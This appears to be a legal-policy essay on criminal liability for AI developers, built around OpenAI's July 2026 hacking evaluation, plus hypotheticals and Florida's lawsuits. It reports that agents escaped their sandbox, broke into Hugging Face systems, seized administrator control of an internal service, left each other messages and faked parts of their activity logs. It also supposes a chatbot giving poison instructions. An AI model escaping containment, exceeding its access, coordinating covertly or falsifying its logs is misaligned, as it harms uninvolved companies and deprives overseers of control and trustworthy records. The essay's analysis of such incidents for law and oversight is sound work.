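In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It ran them as agents in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, with some of their usual safeguards switched off to show their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents got onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. Much of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and announced the incident on 21 July. By then, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion itself.

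The report also describes several earlier warnings. By 26 May, agents in training had found a way onto the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed some unauthorised access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a hacking evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took it offline, made changes and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

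Outside investigators examined the agents' behaviour more closely than OpenAI's conduct. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two people from METR, which evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Redwood Research says they took no payment and that their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been. A prosecutor would need evidence on these excluded subjects to prove fault.

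State law also did not clearly require OpenAI to report the attack. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share. Only the category for models that deceive their developers could apply, because the other three require harm that did not occur. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, though public reports did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The exception for evaluations arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, not an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena considered the required increase in catastrophic risk the hardest part to establish, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

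They were writing in July, before the outside investigators found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, as Mission Local reports. That finding makes deception easier to prove but does not settle whether the risk was catastrophic. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exception is narrower than that and covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception. But a senior official at California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI did disclose it to the European AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

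Nobody died, so a death-based offence would not apply however careless the company had been. None of the draft's control duties existed in July 2026 either, and a new criminal law could not apply to past conduct. But suppose the duties had been in force and the test environment had fallen short of the containment standard. (The draft must allow companies to switch safeguards off inside proper containment, because otherwise it would ban the tests that show how dangerous a model is.)

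The argument over fault would probably focus on 7 July, when OpenAI resumed a type of hacking test two days after learning that agents in one had taken control of one of its own systems. OpenAI could answer that it had fixed the weakness it found and reported it to the software's maker, and that the agents then used a different, previously unknown flaw. Failing to spot an unknown flaw is not gross negligence, but relying on the same barrier so soon after it had failed might be. People at OpenAI also knew different things. The staff who responded in June had seen that agents were leaving each other messages, but OpenAI says the importance of this was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. A jury could reasonably decide either way on whether OpenAI was grossly negligent.

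If the law did not presume danger to life, prosecutors would have trouble proving it. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) said the evidence suggested that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test, so they had no evident reason to attack a hospital. Under clause 3, OpenAI would have to prove that its inadequate containment put nobody's life in danger. That would be difficult, because the agents had shown that they would break into an uninvolved company's systems when those seemed useful. If OpenAI failed, it would be guilty of the basic offence. A court could fine it and order it to make the improvements it has promised. The staff member who advised against stopping the test in June would not be liable for an honest mistake.

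The case also shows that clause 7 needs to cover reports made in stages. OpenAI announced the attack within two days of detecting suspicious activity but took another five weeks to publish the details. Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a rapid report would interfere with the response, the law could accept a simple notice first and a fuller report later. The draft should protect both the notice and the report, since otherwise a company would have good reason to stop after the notice. Prosecutors could still use the original logs.

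For now, the authorities must rely on civil law. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the attack and sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

### An unreported incident and a later death

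Suppose Company A is testing an AI agent that escapes through a flaw in software that many developers and hospitals use. The agent gets into a clinic's appointment system before engineers shut it down, but nobody is hurt. Company A's head of safety knows the flaw is still there but tells neither the authorities nor the software's maker, because the company is about to sell shares. Six months later, an agent at Company B escapes through the same flaw and disables a hospital's computers, and a patient dies.

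Company A may have broken no reporting law, for the same reasons that OpenAI probably did not. The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would suit this case better. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that three of the bill's four categories of incident require no harm, and that companies would have 72 hours to report. If such a rule were in force, Company A would have knowingly suppressed a required report of a continuing danger, which is enough for the basic offence. If it had merely missed the deadline through confusion, it would face only a regulatory fine.

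The patient's death is harder to attribute to Company A, which did not train the agent or run the test and had no control over Company B. Clause 4 therefore does not let prosecutors rely on the match between the hidden danger and the death when the death involves another company's model. AI developers use similar methods, and their models tend to misbehave in similar ways, so without this limit almost any concealed incident would match some later disaster. Prosecutors would instead have to prove that the patient would have lived if Company A had reported the incident.

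Occasionally they might succeed. One company's disclosure can prompt another to act. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its own evaluations and found three intrusions it had missed, Slabe reports. If the software's maker normally fixed such flaws within a day, and Company B installed the fixes automatically, a jury could be sure that a report would have saved the patient. But the report might have been too brief to help, since Arnold and Llerena say the existing state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. They add that some states limit officials' sharing of what companies tell them about the internal use of their models. A legislature should fix both problems before it severely punishes anyone for not filing a report.

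Company A would therefore usually be guilty only of the basic offence, but the fine could still be large. If 200 hospitals use the software, and the hidden flaw adds a one-in-10,000 chance at each hospital of an attack that kills five people, the expected harm is 200 × 0.0001 × 5, or 0.1 deaths. At the official American value of a life, that is $1.42 million. If only one in ten such concealments is discovered, the fine should be at least $14.2 million, whether or not the patient survived.

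Company B could be convicted of the higher offence if its containment fell grossly short of the standard and better containment would have prevented the death. It would then have a homicide conviction, while Company A, which knew about the flaw, would not. Many people would think Company A deserved the conviction more. A legislature that agreed could extend the matching rule to other companies' models where the concealed flaw was identical, but courts would then convict some companies of deaths that reporting the flaw would not have prevented.

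### A user who kills

In the last case, regulations require chatbots above a certain level of capability to have a safeguard against helping people make poisons. The chief executive knows the safeguard is not ready but releases the chatbot without it to beat a competitor. A user asks the chatbot how to make a poison, follows its instructions and kills his neighbour.

The company has knowingly breached a listed duty. Prosecutors don't need to estimate how many users would commit such a murder, because the court presumes the danger. To prove the higher offence, they need the chat logs and a working version of the safeguard. Suppose investigators repeat the user's request 1,000 times with the safeguard on and the model refuses every time, and the user's search history shows weeks of failed attempts to find the instructions elsewhere. A jury could then be sure that the safeguard would have saved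 the neighbour. If the model refused only 900 times, the prosecution would probably fail on causation, as in *Broughton*, and the company would be guilty only of the basic offence.

The user is guilty of murder, but under clause 4 his choice does not excuse the company, which is guilty of a lesser crime for leaving out the safeguard. The chief executive could go to prison because he knew it was missing. The company's fine would cover the expected harm and its profit from the early release, with one modest increase for the death.

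Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI resembles this case less than it first appears. The state sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, alleging that they had ignored safety warnings and concealed ChatGPT's risks from the public. *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the complaint refers to two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had asked ChatGPT questions. One is the attack at Florida State University. The other case that the state has publicly linked to ChatGPT, the killing of two University of South Florida students in April 2026, was apparently not a shooting. Investigators allege that a roommate stabbed them (WUSF, 2026).

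The suit is civil, with counts that include deceptive trade practices, negligence and product liability (Engadget, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged 'exploitation of users'*, 2026). The state wants damages and an end to the practices it complains of. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Later that month, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026).

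The criminal investigation that Florida opened in April is separate and was still under way when the state sued, according to the Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). CP24's *Prosecutors say suspect in missing students killings asked ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Uthmeier had also said he would extend the investigation to the University of South Florida killings. News reports up to early December mentioned no charges against OpenAI.

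OpenAI denies responsibility. It told reporters that its models had repeatedly encouraged both users to seek real-world support, and that it had cooperated with the police in both cases. It also says that ChatGPT gave the university gunman only factual information (Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders*, 2026). In a private lawsuit over the same attack, it argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

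The draft offence would probably not apply to either Florida case, because the state's claims do not depend on a missing safeguard that the law required. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that in December a coalition of American prosecutors was still urging AI companies to expand their safeguards against planning gun violence. Causation would also be difficult to prove. The university gunman could have found out when the campus was busy by going there. The man accused of killing the two students asked what would happen if someone put a body in a rubbish bag and threw it in a dumpster, and ChatGPT replied that the question sounded dangerous, but refusing to discuss how to dispose of a body does not prevent a killing.

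A warning to the police might have saved the students, because the user asked the chatbot days before they disappeared. But the draft requires a warning only when the company knows of an imminent risk of death, and an automatic reply from a chatbot does not show that anyone at the company knew. A legislature could require human review of such conversations, but this would mean monitoring many people with innocent reasons for asking, such as crime novelists.

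### How each case would end

The table assumes that all three offences use the same listed duties and levels of fault. The endangerment offence requires prosecutors to prove a real danger to life.

| Case | Death-based offence | Endangerment offence | Two-tier draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, if a containment duty had applied | No offence, because nobody died | Probably not guilty, because danger to life is hard to prove | Guilty of the basic offence if the company was grossly negligent and cannot disprove the danger |
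| Company A's unreported incident | Not guilty unless a report would have saved the patient | Guilty if the hidden flaw endangered patients | Guilty of the basic offence; guilty of the higher one only if a report would have saved the patient |
| Poisoning after a release without the safeguard | Guilty if the safeguard would have prevented the death | Guilty if prosecutors can prove the danger, but the conviction does not mention the death | Guilty of the higher offence if the safeguard would have prevented the death, and otherwise of the basic one |

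### Signs of a badly made draft

- An inspector who finds a dangerous breach on a day when nobody has died has nothing to charge.
- The offence refers to "appropriate safeguards", and no regulation or official says what they are.
- A company can reduce its liability by promising less in its safety framework, running fewer tests or not monitoring its agents.
- The duties begin only when a model goes on sale, so they would have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.
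- Switching off a safeguard for a properly contained test is a crime.
- A late form can lead to the same sentence as a missing safeguard.
- The draft says "causes death" but does not deal with users who kill deliberately, other models that would have given the same help, or reports that nobody would have acted on.
- Reporting a breach costs the company more than hiding it.
- Incident reports go to an office that can neither stop the danger nor warn anyone else.
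- The fine for the breach is trivial, and the fine after a disaster is more than the company could ever pay.
- The easiest person to convict is the engineer who was on duty that night.
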